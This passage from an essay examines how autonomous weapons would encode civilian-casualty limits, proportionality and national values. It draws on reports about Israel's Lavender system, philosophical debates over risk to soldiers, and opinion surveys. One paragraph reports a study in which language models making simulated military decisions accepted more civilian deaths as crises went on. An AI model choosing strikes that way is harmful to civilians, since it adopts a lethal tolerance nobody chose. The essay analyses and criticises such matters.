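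The Pentagon removed the limits from its doctrine in 2018, saying it had not found them "effective or useful". Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, disagreed, because in his experience civilian harm falls when senior leaders give commanders a clear, low limit. The Pentagon had no statistics on how well its own tools for estimating civilian harm worked, so neither side could prove its case.

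### A limit is an approval threshold

A casualty limit of ten determines only who must decide on a strike, and a strike on either side of the limit may be lawful or unlawful. Nine expected civilian deaths would be excessive if the target were a single sentry, but fifteen might not be if it were a headquarters directing an offensive. Gersten says that when he phoned General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, for authority to exceed a limit, Austin left the judgment to him "100 times out of 100". Even a limit of zero therefore did not prohibit strikes expected to kill civilians.

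Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer quoted in Arab News's *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, said that 15 civilian deaths may be proportionate in some cases and definitely not in others. She argued that nobody can therefore set a tolerable number for a whole category of targets and call every strike within it lawful. Proportionality weighs expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, so a casualty limit alone cannot determine whether a strike is proportionate.

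The distinction is harder to keep once software applies the limit. Suppose the state sets the drone's limit at five expected deaths. The bomb, with six expected deaths, has to be referred to a higher commander, and the missile, with one, doesn't. An autonomous drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a higher commander. Its makers can treat the limit as a ban, which makes the state's rule stricter than written. They can also treat any strike below the limit as approved, and then the drone will fire its missile at a convoy carrying only tents, because nobody weighs the one expected death against the value of the target.

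### Israeli limits after October 2023

Late in 2024 the New York Times reported that the Israeli military had loosened its limits on risk to civilians immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the newspaper found that the military had authorised mid-ranking officers to strike a wide range of military targets where up to 20 civilians were at risk. A second order, issued on the night of 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Ynetnews reported that the command lifted the daily limit two days later, after which officers could approve any number of strikes they judged lawful.

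Israeli military sources described the limit of 500 as a precaution to hold down the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, worried that mid-level officers might have understood it as a quota. Both could be right, since officers given a limit also learn how much they are allowed to do. The army, as quoted in The Forward, said it had changed its rules of engagement but had always used lawful means and methods.

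The most detailed allegations concern Lavender, an Israeli decision support system. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described it to +972 Magazine for *‘Lavender’* (2024). Fortune (2024) noted that the magazine and its sister publication, Local Call, shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian. According to the officers, Lavender rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. People above a chosen threshold became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at the peak. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correctly identified, and the army then let officers rely on the results. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

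Two of the sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender marked. Before the war it had allowed none for such low-ranking targets. They said that on several occasions it approved more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a battalion or brigade commander.

Israel denies most of this. In a statement that the Guardian printed as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the military called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must independently verify every target. On a page about its data tools, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) adds that an operational commander approves each strike after assessing its expected advantage and civilian harm, and that its procedures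 don't permit strikes "on a category basis".

These accounts are partly compatible. The military describes what its procedures require, and the officers describe what they say happened under pressure in the autumn of 2023. A military can require a separate assessment for every strike while some of its officers stop assessing once the expected deaths are below 20. The evidence that a higher limit existed is fairly strong, because two newsrooms reported similar figures and Israel acknowledged changing its rules of engagement. The claim that officers treated the limit as blanket permission rests on anonymous testimony that the military disputes.

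If the reports are accurate, the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter rose from zero to as many as 20 within weeks, under the same treaties and customary law. By comparison, Gersten gave the American limit as 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Yet in the experiment, a few years before the war, Israeli officers had been the more cautious group. A nation's tolerance for civilian deaths evidently changes, so an engineer cannot look it up once and build it in.

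Lavender's threshold was another such number. One officer said that they attacked at a lower rating on days with too few targets, and that a broader definition of "Hamas operative" brought in police and civil defence workers. So distinction also leaves open how sure an attacker must be, even though it looks like a yes-or-no rule.

### Where states read the rules differently

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I provides that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian, but states disagree about how strong this presumption is. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it doesn't override the duty to protect the troops. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption. A revision in July 2023 reversed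 this and instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

None of these versions gives a probability. If the drone's classifier accurately assigns an 80 per cent probability that a truck belongs to the convoy, one in five such trucks is civilian on average. A lawyer could call that substantial doubt or an acceptable basis for an attack. The state that sets the threshold at 80 or 95 per cent makes that judgment in advance for every truck the drone assesses.

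A second disagreement is over who counts as a member of an armed group. The Israeli military told the Guardian that anyone identified as a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, is a lawful target, and that all law-abiding countries share this view. The Red Cross's 2009 guidance limits membership to people whose continuous function is to take a direct part in fighting, so a cook or an accountant who works for the group remains a civilian. Two systems with the same sensors and accuracy would produce target lists of different lengths if their makers used different definitions to label the training data.

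The third difference is about which rules apply. States that have not joined the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel, must decide which of its articles also bind them as custom. A state can accept the rule on proportionality without accepting the neighbouring articles. The United States, for example, long resisted the presumption of civilian status. In practice the defence ministry's own lawyers decide, and in 2023 the Pentagon's lawyers changed their minds about that presumption, although the treaty had not changed.

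These differences are small compared with the spread of answers in the experiment. They are also easier to handle, because a ministry can write down which interpretation it follows and other governments can object to it. Very few governments have published the number of civilian deaths they would accept in an attack on a headquarters.

### Defect or deliberate margin?

Statman and colleagues see the disagreement among experts as a serious weakness. If experts can't agree before an attack, they can't agree afterwards either, so a court or inquiry has little basis for judging a commander. In a later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, three members of the team doubt that such experts can offer practical guidance at all, and suggest treating proportionality as a matter of the character and virtues of the people who decide.

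Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli law professor who replied to the study, thinks lawyers can reduce the vagueness. He traces the disagreement to the wording of the rule, clashing moral intuitions about killing innocent people, and different estimates of the military advantage. The estimates should differ less if planners state the advantage in concrete terms, where possible as lives saved. He also proposes that planners ask how many of their own civilians an enemy could justifiably kill for a similar advantage, and apply the same limit to their own attacks. An engineer could use this test, but a government convinced that its cause is just may reject the comparison.

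Amichai Cohen, another law professor, answers that the drafters left the term vague on purpose. On his reading, the rule protects civilians mainly by obliging commanders to gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, give warnings and investigate when civilians die. He notes that in the few international trials where someone was convicted of disproportionate attacks, the accused had also failed to take precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone for the number of deaths alone. Vagueness also has a military advantage. David Deptula, a retired American general, told Defense Daily that if attacks certain to kill civilians were always illegal, enemies would surround themselves with civilians for protection. Any published legal limit on civilian deaths would have a similar effect, since a defender would know how many people to move next to a headquarters.

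Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan partly agree with Cohen. They point out that experts agree about extreme cases, and that "excessive" may have been meant to cover only those. They would keep the rule, reserve criminal convictions for rare cases, and rely more on the duty to avoid unnecessary harm. In doubtful cases, they would have states hold fire, except perhaps in a war for survival.

For human commanders, Cohen has the better argument. A margin is tolerable when the person using it knows the circumstances and has to answer for the result. With an autonomous weapon, the first condition is no longer met. The drone over the convoy needs a value of V, or a procedure that amounts to one, and whoever sets it reduces a range of defensible judgments to a single answer. Software can apply the agreed part of the law by refusing strikes that nearly every expert would condemn. In the wide range of cases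 where experts disagree, the state has to choose, and it would be more honest to record its choice as a national value than to label it "IHL".

A state still makes a choice when it leaves the figure unset. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which general-purpose language models chose military actions, and scored each model's tolerance for civilian deaths on a scale adapted from American casualty limits. Llama 3.1 averaged 28.4 and Gemini 2.5 averaged 17.6. Across all the models, the score rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 towards the end. Newer models have since replaced these, and none of those tested had been adapted for military use, so the scores are a poor guide to systems in service. But a ministry that used either model to plan strikes would have adopted a tolerance for civilian deaths that nobody at Meta or Google had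 set out to choose.

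## May a state value its own soldiers above foreign civilians?

How many civilian deaths a state will tolerate depends on what it gains, which is often safety for its own soldiers. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO pilots bombed from high altitude, out of range of Serbian anti-aircraft fire, and NATO lost nobody in combat. As McMahan (2010) argues in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, this also killed more civilians than flying lower would have. Hardly anyone thinks that soldiers should ignore their own safety, or that they may protect it regardless of the harm to others. People disagree about the cases in between, and about whether a state may value foreign civilians less than its own people. Two Israelis have made the most detailed case that a state may put its soldiers first.

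### Kasher and Yadlin's argument

Asa Kasher, a philosopher, advised the Israeli military's College of National Defense, and Amos Yadlin, a general, had commanded it. In 2005 they published a doctrine for fighting terrorists who operate among civilians. Its central argument runs as follows:

1. A soldier is "a citizen in uniform", whose life is as precious as anyone else's.
2. A state's prime duty is to protect its citizens, so it needs a compelling reason to endanger one of them, in or out of uniform.
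3. A state must also protect foreigners under its effective control, for example in territory it occupies, but it has no such responsibility for foreigners elsewhere.
4. When terrorists mix with civilians in a place the state doesn't control, the state isn't responsible for the mixing.
5. The state therefore has no compelling reason to endanger its soldiers to spare the bystanders there.

The doctrine gives first priority to the state's own civilians, then to foreign civilians under its control, then to its soldiers, and last to uninvolved foreign civilians elsewhere. Forces must still minimise civilian harm and respect proportionality, so soldiers' safety does not justify every measure.

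As McMahan points out, the first premise shows only that a soldier's life counts as much as a civilian's, which nobody in the debate denies. The case for preferring soldiers depends on the claims about the state's duties.

These claims fit badly with IHL. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, finds nothing in the law of war that distinguishes between civilians by nationality. A defender of the doctrine could reply that IHL requires only feasible precautions, and that a precaution that endangers soldiers isn't feasible. But that would also excuse soldiers from taking such precautions for their own civilians, whom the doctrine ranks above soldiers. The ranking is better understood as a national value than as an interpretation of the law.

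### Margalit and Walzer's reply

Many Israelis believed that the doctrine had influenced how the army fought in Gaza in the winter of 2008–2009. A few months later the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer attacked it in an essay. Their rule, which Rocker quotes in *Bombing civilians* (2009), is that soldiers should fight near the other side's civilians "with the same care" as if those civilians were their own. They argued that soldiers accept a special risk by putting on a uniform and should not shift it onto people who cannot injure anyone. They also thought that respecting the line between combatants and noncombatants keeps wars smaller, because enemies can agree on that line even when they agree on nothing else.

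They supported the rule with four versions of one case, which Luban retells. Hezbollah captures an Israeli kibbutz, and Israeli soldiers must retake it with civilians inside. The civilians are first Israelis, then American Jews who came to support Israel, then Americans who came to protest against it, and finally Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has moved in as human shields. Most people think the soldiers should take the same risks for the American visitors as for the Israelis. If neither foreign citizenship nor opposition to Israel reduces the risk soldiers should take for civilians, it is hard to see why they should take less for the villagers.

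Kasher and Yadlin answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books in June 2009. They said the kibbutz was under Israel's effective control, so their doctrine would protect all four groups. They accepted that soldiers should bear some burden to spare civilians, but said it need not involve danger. As an example, they cited the more than 150,000 warning phone calls the army had made before and during the Gaza operation. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army that has to fight its way into a place doesn't control it. They added that warnings are never enough, because some people are too old or sick to leave, or have nowhere to go. They said an army therefore has to find out whether the civilians have left, which is dangerous.

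Kasher and Yadlin later described effective control as established authority that a state can enforce, by battle if necessary. This definition separates the kibbutz from Gaza, but mainly by legal jurisdiction. Jurisdiction doesn't explain how carefully a soldier should shoot, though it may explain who should run the police and the hospitals.

Kasher and Yadlin had a stronger point about what the state owes the soldier. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016), they imagine a conscript who asks what justifies the danger he is being sent into. The state can point to the mission, but they think it cannot justify extra danger that serves only to reduce harm to the terrorists' neighbours. They call this "excessive risk" and deny that they want soldiers to run no risk at all. They also complain that Walzer's standard, "some risk", is too vague for an army because every commander would interpret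 it differently.

Walzer answered that the state can give the conscript a good reason to accept more risk: to avoid killing innocent people. He also seems right that Kasher and Yadlin's doctrine already includes some extra risk, because they accept proportionality. If the safest attack would cause excessive civilian harm, soldiers must attack in a more dangerous way or not at all. The complaint about vagueness is also fair, especially for anyone writing software, but "excessive risk" is no easier to program than "some risk".

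### Protecting people and not killing them

McMahan agrees with Margalit and Walzer that Kasher and Yadlin's doctrine is wrong but finds most of their reasons weak. His main objection rests on an analogy. Suppose a mother sends her son on a dangerous errand and, because she has a duty to protect him, tells him to keep himself safe even if bystanders get hurt. Her instruction gives him no more right to hurt them than he would have if he were an orphan. Likewise, a state's duty to protect its soldiers can't give them more right to harm third parties. The doctrine also oddly implies that Palestinian fighters could never claim the same priority, however just their cause, because they have no state with a duty to protect them.

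McMahan gives two main reasons why soldiers should accept risk. The first is that danger is part of the job, as it is in firefighting. The second is that killing an innocent person is generally worse than letting one die, even when the person who will die is oneself. The second reason applies to all soldiers, but a later letter to The New York Review of Books objected that the first fits professionals and not Israeli conscripts, who never chose the job. McMahan thinks conscripts also have the duty if the conscription is just, though he allows that people forced unjustly into uniform may not.

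McMahan also makes exceptions. Suppose a government holds 100 civilians and will shoot 50 of them, picked at random. A rescue that kills five of the prisoners raises each one's chance of survival from 50 to 95 per cent. He thinks the rescuers should prefer it to an equally effective rescue that kills five bystanders, because the prisoners benefit from the risk. Soldiers may also protect themselves in ways that endanger civilians if a just cause would otherwise fail for lack of soldiers. McMahan's discussion of giving soldiers priority covers only just wars, and he thinks such priority is plainly indefensible in an unjust one. A defence ministry can't make the justice of its war a condition in software, since almost every government believes its war is just.

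These objections still allow a state some partiality towards its own side. Margalit and Walzer, replying to Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, agreed that a state owes its citizens health care and police protection that it doesn't owe foreigners. It may likewise risk commandos to rescue its own hostages without doing the same for another state's. Luban explains the limit by arguing that soldiers have a special duty to protect their own people from the enemy's violence, but owe everyone care in how they use violence themselves. Similarly, nobody may drive less carefully abroad because the pedestrians are foreigners. Soldiers may choose to take heroic risks for their compatriots, but the minimum of care is the same for all civilians.

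The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that special duties sometimes outweigh the duty not to harm. Otherwise no country could justifiably fight a war to defend its people, since every war harms innocents. Luban replies that soldiers rarely have to choose between abandoning their compatriots and flattening a building, because they can usually attack at closer range and with more care. This reply works only where a more careful attack is available, as it is for the drone over the convoy, which can use the small missile.

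### The drone's choice in numbers

Let w be the weight of a civilian's life relative to a soldier's. At w = 1 they count equally, and at w = 0.5 two civilians count as much as one soldier. With the illustrative figures for the convoy, the expected loss, measured in soldiers' lives, is 0.1 + 6w for the large bomb, 0.6 + w for the small missile and 2 for holding fire.

| w | Large bomb | Small missile | Hold fire | Lowest cost |
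|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 2 | Bomb |
| 1 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 2 | Missile |
| 2 | 12.1 | 2.6 | 2 | Hold fire |

The bomb's total, 0.1 + 6w, is lower than the missile's, 0.6 + w, when w is below 0.1. The missile's total is lower than the total for holding fire, 2, when w is below 1.4. The drone therefore drops the bomb if w is below 0.1, fires the missile if w is between 0.1 and 1.4, and holds fire if w is above 1.4.

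A state would choose the bomb only if it valued one of its soldiers more than ten foreign civilians. A government that valued its soldier at five civilians (w = 0.2) and one that valued soldiers and civilians equally would both fire the missile. Their philosophical disagreement would affect the choice if the bomb were less destructive. With two expected civilian deaths instead of six, a government would choose the bomb whenever w was below 0.5, so the two would choose different weapons.

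Kasher and Yadlin give a ranking but no value for w. A programmer could implement the ranking as a strict priority, minimising the state's own losses first and counting foreign civilians only to break ties. The drone would then choose the bomb no matter how many people were in the apartment block, unless a separate proportionality check stopped it. Kasher and Yadlin insist on proportionality, so software that implemented only the ranking would misrepresent their position. The software would also need data on who controls the ground. If the state occupied the district around the hospital, the patients would rank above the soldiers instead of below them.

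Luban uses a similar measure, the risk transfer ratio. It divides the risk a tactic adds for civilians by the risk it removes for soldiers. Choosing the bomb over the missile adds an average of five civilian deaths and prevents an average of half a soldier's death, a ratio of 10. Because lives have equal worth, Luban rules out any ratio above 1, and he thinks a soldier's professional honour may require a much lower one.

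Luban illustrates the measure with Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who threw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first, in case there were civilians inside. Luban supposes that shouting gave Richards a 50 per cent chance of injury if there were Germans below, while silence meant certain harm to any civilians. If only one occupied cellar in ten held Germans, the danger to Richards was 5 per cent per cellar and the ratio was 20, not the 2 we would get by assuming Germans in every cellar. (It is 18 if we also allow for the cellars without civilians.) The same mistake is easy to make with the drone, where the 2 soldiers' deaths must be an average over all the convoys that get through, including those that never meet any troops.

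The critics of the bomb may disagree with each other about the missile. Compared with holding fire, the missile on average kills one civilian and saves 1.4 soldiers, or about 0.7 civilians killed per soldier saved. That satisfies Luban's basic limit, though perhaps not his idea of honour. McMahan holds that defenders may kill bystanders only if they prevent significantly more harm than they cause, and this margin is thin. On his view, the drone should probably hold fire unless the convoy threatens more than those two soldiers.

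### What IHL adds to the sum

The sum counts only deaths and leaves out injuries, wrecked homes and damage to the hospital, which also count as civilian harm under IHL. It also leaves out any military advantage of stopping the convoy beyond the soldiers saved, such as depriving an enemy position of ammunition. Finally, the sum applies only if the vehicles are a military objective. Without that condition, a low enough w would favour bombing a column of refugees to save a soldier, which the principle of distinction forbids whatever the value of w.

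The duty of precautions can also require the missile where a low w favors the bomb, but it is unsettled how much danger to soldiers makes a precaution unfeasible. Luban reports that some delegations at the treaty negotiations wanted the success of military operations to count in deciding what is "feasible", and that the ICRC called this too broad in its commentary.

Soldiers' safety has a place in the law. IBEI's *Force Protection and Constant Care in the Laws of War* quotes the American tribunal in the Hostages Case, which allowed belligerents to seek victory "with the least possible expenditure of time, life, and money", subject to the laws of war. Kasher and Yadlin count reduced risk to soldiers as part of the military advantage. Luban agrees, and infers that an attacker may never cause more additional civilian deaths than the number of soldiers it saves. This is stricter than the treaty,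 which prohibits "excessive" harm, not simply greater harm. But Luban has good reason to exclude political benefits. If a government could count its voters' dislike of military casualties as a military advantage, the states whose voters disliked them most would have the most latitude to kill foreign civilians.

At w = 1, the sum also makes holding fire a mistake, although the targeting rules always allow it.

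### When the attacker is a machine

The drone has no pilot for the convoy to hurt. All the soldiers' deaths in the example happen elsewhere, after the convoy has got through. The state therefore has no soldier at the scene who could be asked to take risks to spare civilians, or who could ask, as the conscript does, why it is sending him into danger. The choice is between killing civilians and failing to stop an enemy from killing troops, and McMahan's distinction between killing and letting die applies to it directly.

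Some writers are troubled by war that carries no risk for a state's own soldiers. Kaempf's *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* treats such "risk-free" war as a challenge to the usual ethics of killing. Another worry is that leaders will use force too readily if none of their soldiers can die. A Lawfare essay rejects this argument as a kind of hostage-taking, because it would keep soldiers in danger and deny civilians the benefit of more accurate weapons in order to pressure politicians. Neither worry helps determine which of the three options the drone should take.

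A more useful proposal is to sacrifice the machine, if necessary, to protect civilians. Suppose flying low lets the drone aim its missile better, which halves the expected civilian deaths per shot from 1 to 0.5. It also gives the enemy a 20 per cent chance of shooting the drone down before it fires. The chance of stopping the convoy then falls from 0.7 to 0.56, so expected deaths among soldiers rise from 0.6 to 0.88. Expected civilian deaths fall to 0.4 rather than 0.5, because the drone is shot down before firing one time in five.

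With a pilot aboard who would die in the crash, the expected loss from the low pass is 0.88 + 0.4w + 0.2, and the low pass is better than the high one only if w is above 0.8. Without a pilot, the last term disappears and the threshold falls to about 0.47. So the machine should take the risk in many cases where a state that somewhat favours its own soldiers would excuse a pilot from taking it. The threshold doesn't fall to zero, because a drone that is shot down can no longer stop convoys.

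Losing the aircraft may also harm the state's troops later. The state has one aircraft fewer to protect them the next day, and the enemy may learn something from the debris. Let L be the average number of soldiers who later die because of the loss. The total for the low pass is then 0.88 + 0.4w + 0.2L. At w = 1, the low pass is still the better choice as long as L is below 1.6, which is high for one drone out of thousands but perhaps not for one of the last three.

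A ministry that wanted its drones to stay high could assume a large L. Luban's discussion of soldiers as military "assets" offers a good argument against this. He objects to counting a soldier once as a human being and again for the lives he may save later, when nobody does the same for civilians, who may also save lives if, for example, one is a surgeon. A drone has no life of its own, so nothing is counted twice, but the future lives it might save are just as speculative. The state should have to show from its own records how many deaths result from losing an aircraft before it lets the machine protect itself by putting civilians at greater risk.

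## Whose values count as a nation's?

Kasher, Yadlin and Margalit, all Israelis, disagreed about how much danger a soldier should accept to spare foreign civilians. A programmer told to build Israel's values into a drone would have to take a side. Officials can avoid the problem by saying that values differ from country to country. That claim can mean several things, and only one of them could excuse a state from a standard it shares with others.

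### Disagreement, pluralism and relativism

The remark may mean only that people disagree about morality. They do, but their disagreement doesn't show that every side is right, or that none is. The American philosopher James Rachels observed that some societies have believed the earth is flat, yet nobody concludes that its shape varies from one society to another.

It may also mean that there are several real values, which can clash and have no common measure. This view is called value pluralism, and its best-known defender was the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin. In the convoy example, protecting troops and sparing patients both matter, and a pluralist may think there is no formula for how much of one is worth how much of the other.

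Suppose a minister can't say whether firing the small missile is better or worse than holding fire. Philosophers test whether two such options are equal by slightly improving one. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to the missile, such as cutting its expected civilian deaths from 1 to 0.95, would make firing it the better choice. If the minister still can't decide, the options aren't equal, and the minister either is unsure which is better or has no common measure for them. The weight w in the earlier calculations requires such a measure, so a strict pluralist would reject w.

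Pluralism still rules some choices out. Suppose the drone also carried an older missile with a 0.6 chance of stopping the convoy and three expected civilian deaths. The state would lose 0.8 soldiers on average, against 0.6 with the small missile, so the older missile is worse for both groups and no ordering of values favours it. Pluralism also does not release a state from a rule it has accepted. States with different priorities have good reason to want common rules, because each needs to know what to expect from the others. Berlin denied being a relativist. He compared relativism to a difference in taste, where one person likes coffee, another likes champagne, and there is nothing more to discuss. He thought nearly all societies share some moral ground.

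Relativism is the view that right and wrong depend on the society. If it is true, a state could say that dropping the large bomb is not wrong for that state because its values permit it. The American Anthropological Association came close to this view in 1947, when it warned the UN against a declaration of human rights that expressed only Western values. It reversed its position in 1999.

The standard objections to relativism are strong. If a society's values settle what is right there, anyone who campaigned against slavery in a society that approved of it was mistaken by definition. Relativism also doesn't support tolerance, though many people adopt it because they think it does. The British philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that people who say "right" means "right for a given society" often conclude that interfering with other societies is wrong for everyone, which their own theory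 doesn't allow.

War adds a further difficulty, because the bomb falls on a different society from the one that drops it. If the attackers' society approves of the strike and the patients' society condemns it, relativism offers no reason why the attackers' view should decide what happens to the patients. In 1975, the American philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a more careful version of relativism, which bases morality on implicit agreements about how to treat one another. That version helps the state even less, because treaties that nearly every state has joined are very strong evidence of agreement.

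### Who speaks for a nation?

Under article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit the state to a treaty, whatever most citizens think. Moral commitments are harder to attribute to a nation. On torture, Congress, the public, the president and his defense secretary could each claim to speak for American values. In 2015 Congress restricted all government interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual, which bans torture. The public, however, had been becoming more accepting of torture. According to the World Economic Forum's *America is more accepting of torture than most other countries* (2016), 65 per cent of Americans rejected the torture of captured fighters in 1999, but by 2016 only Nigerians and Israelis, among 16 nationalities, were more comfortable with it than Americans. In January 2017 President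 Trump said he believed torture worked but would defer to his defense secretary, James Mattis, a retired general who disagreed.

It is no easier to identify a nation's values from its traditions. The Israeli army's ethics code, which Kasher helped write in the 1990s, includes "purity of arms", the ideal that soldiers should not harm noncombatants. This ideal is older than the state of Israel. Kasher considered his later doctrine compatible with it, but his critics could cite it against him.

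For a weapon, the only workable approach is to treat a nation's values as the ones its government adopts through its lawful procedures, preferably in public. Engineers then know whose instructions to follow, but those instructions may still be wrong, and a government may adopt values that most of its citizens don't hold.

### What people say about sparing civilians

The broadest evidence on what citizens think is the ICRC's *People on War* (2016), a survey of 16 countries. Pollsters asked whether fighters who attack to weaken the enemy should avoid civilians as much as possible or attack them too. The table gives some of the answers from the ICRC's full data report. The remaining respondents didn't know or refused to answer.

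| Country | Sample | Method | Avoid civilians | Attack civilians too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,000 | Online | 78% | 9% |
| United Kingdom | 1,000 | Online | 87% | 3% |
| France | 818 | Telephone | 89% | 5% |
| Israel | 829 | Telephone and online | 88% | 6% |
| China | 1,000 | Online | 88% | 11% |
| Yemen | 802 | Telephone | 98% | 0% |
| South Sudan | 800 | Telephone | 49% | 31% |
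| All 16 countries | 17,762 | Mixed | 83% | 8% |

Some of these samples represent their nations poorly. The Chinese respondents were internet users in large cities, and the South Sudanese respondents all lived in the capital, Juba. Still, the principle of distinction and the protection of hospitals both have wide support. Across all the countries, 82 per cent of respondents said attacks on hospitals, ambulances and health workers were wrong, and 13 per cent said they were part of war.

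Agreement weakened when the question mentioned a military gain. The pollsters asked about attacking enemy fighters in populated towns or villages when the attackers know that many civilians will die. Overall, 59 per cent called this wrong and 34 per cent called it part of war. The share calling it wrong was 78 per cent in countries affected by armed conflict, but only 50 per cent in Switzerland and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

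Such an attack can satisfy IHL's requirements of proportionality and precautions, so anyone who thinks it is always wrong has a stricter standard than the law. The 34 per cent should therefore not be read as rejecting IHL. But 36 per cent thought one side's violations give the other side the right to violate the law too, which departs more clearly from IHL. Forty-eight per cent disagreed.

### What people say when their own side would pay

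In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran a survey experiment in which American, British, French and Israeli citizens judged nuclear and conventional strikes with different effects. A majority or near majority in each country would support nuclear weapons where they worked better than conventional ones, though support fell as civilian deaths rose. Israelis were the most willing to use force, the British were the least willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians, and the French and Americans were about the same as each other. According to the Belfer Center's seminar announcement for the study, *Public Opinion on the Nuclear Taboo and Non-Combatant Immunity Norms*, the samples were representative, and almost a third of respondents would kill 100,000 foreign civilians to prevent a terrorist attack that would kill 3,000 of their compatriots.

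This ranking does not match the answers to the Red Cross question, which asked only about the principle. There, the British, French and Israelis gave almost identical answers, and the Americans were the least protective of civilians. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the comparison is rough. But a ministry that knew only that 88 per cent of Israelis or 87 per cent of Britons want to spare civilians would know little about how much they would give up to do so. Dill and colleagues found that a preference for compatriots over foreigners and a desire for retribution help explain why individuals differ.

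In an earlier American survey by two of the same political scientists, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, respondents chose between continuing a ground invasion of Iran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Stanford News (2017) quoted Sagan's summary that 60 per cent would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid those losses. Support extended to conventional weapons. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reported that 67 per cent preferred a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the invasion.

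Accepting 2 million civilian deaths to save 20,000 soldiers implies a civilian weight w of at most 0.01. If a government took its weight from this majority, its drone would choose the large bomb, because the weight would be well below the threshold of 0.1. The strike on the city would also violate the principle of distinction, because it would kill civilians deliberately.

Approval is a weak measure of what people want, though. Sagan and Valentino asked whether respondents would support the president's decision even if they would have chosen differently, and just over 59 per cent said yes whether the nuclear strike would kill 100,000 or 2 million. Some of that support may reflect loyalty to a president in wartime. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes fourteen online surveys that used a similar Iranian scenario but varied the number of American deaths. In its supplementary tables,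 which cover about 200 people at each level, about 15 per cent preferred a strike that would kill 2 million civilians to the ground war when the scenario mentioned no American deaths, and about 36 per cent did when it projected 40,000. Most people preferred the ground war at every level.

People also judge a strike by who carries it out. Schwartz (2024) ran three survey experiments in the United States and one in India, changing only the country that used nuclear weapons. Respondents approved of a strike by an ally or partner about as much as one by their own government, but were less likely to approve of the same strike by another country. The pattern also held for conventional weapons. These answers are hard to treat as a moral standard, because a standard should apply equally to the same strike whoever carries it out. They seem to reflect loyalty to a group that includes allies more than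 a moral judgment of the strike.

### What a majority can and can't justify

A government considering an unlawful strike can't rely on its voters to stop it if most of them accept such killing. Sagan called American support for protecting noncombatants "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war". The researchers evidently didn't think the majority had settled what was right. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a published debate about the survey, they described the public support they had found as "deeply troubling" and proposed research on how to reduce it.

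The majority doesn't change the law either, since customary law depends on states, not polls. The Martens Clause may seem to give public opinion legal weight because it appeals to public conscience, and campaigners have cited polls against autonomous weapons on that basis. But they can't consistently ignore the polls on Iran unless they can explain why one set of answers expresses conscience and the other doesn't.

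Conscience may be what people think after reflection. Schwartz reviews studies in which support for nuclear strikes fell after researchers reminded people of ethical norms or vividly described what would happen to civilians. Pollsters for the Red Cross told respondents who accepted the torture of captured fighters that their own country had agreed to ban it. In response, 37 per cent changed their minds, but almost 60 per cent still thought torture was sometimes or always acceptable. Reflection seems to bring people's views closer to IHL, but a state can't assume that informed citizens will agree with it.

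Another, simpler reason not to let a national majority decide is that the people its weapons endanger have no say. The Iranians were not consulted, and the patients beside the convoy cannot vote in the attacking state's elections. A vote can give a government authority over the people who took part in it or could have, so the case for majority rule is weakest when none of the people at risk could vote.

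### Principles that people with different values could share

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls described an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religious or philosophical outlooks support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. Much of IHL fits this description. Islamic tradition attributes to Abu Bakr, the first caliph, an order not to kill women, children or the old. The Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in the American Civil War, told soldiers to spare unarmed citizens "as much as the exigencies of war will admit". These rules were made for different reasons, but a drone could follow either rule without being given the reasons for it.

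Rawls contrasted such a consensus with a truce, which lasts only while it suits both sides. The mine ban may have been something in between, because the five states that left it still endorsed the rest of international humanitarian law.

Rawls's principles are less strict than international humanitarian law (IHL). In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that liberal societies and decent non-liberal ones would agree to respect human rights and observe limits in war. But he made an exception for a "supreme emergency", and thought it might have justified Britain's bombing of German cities while Britain stood alone. IHL has no such exception, so a state that programmed its weapons according to Rawls would have to remove it to comply with the law.

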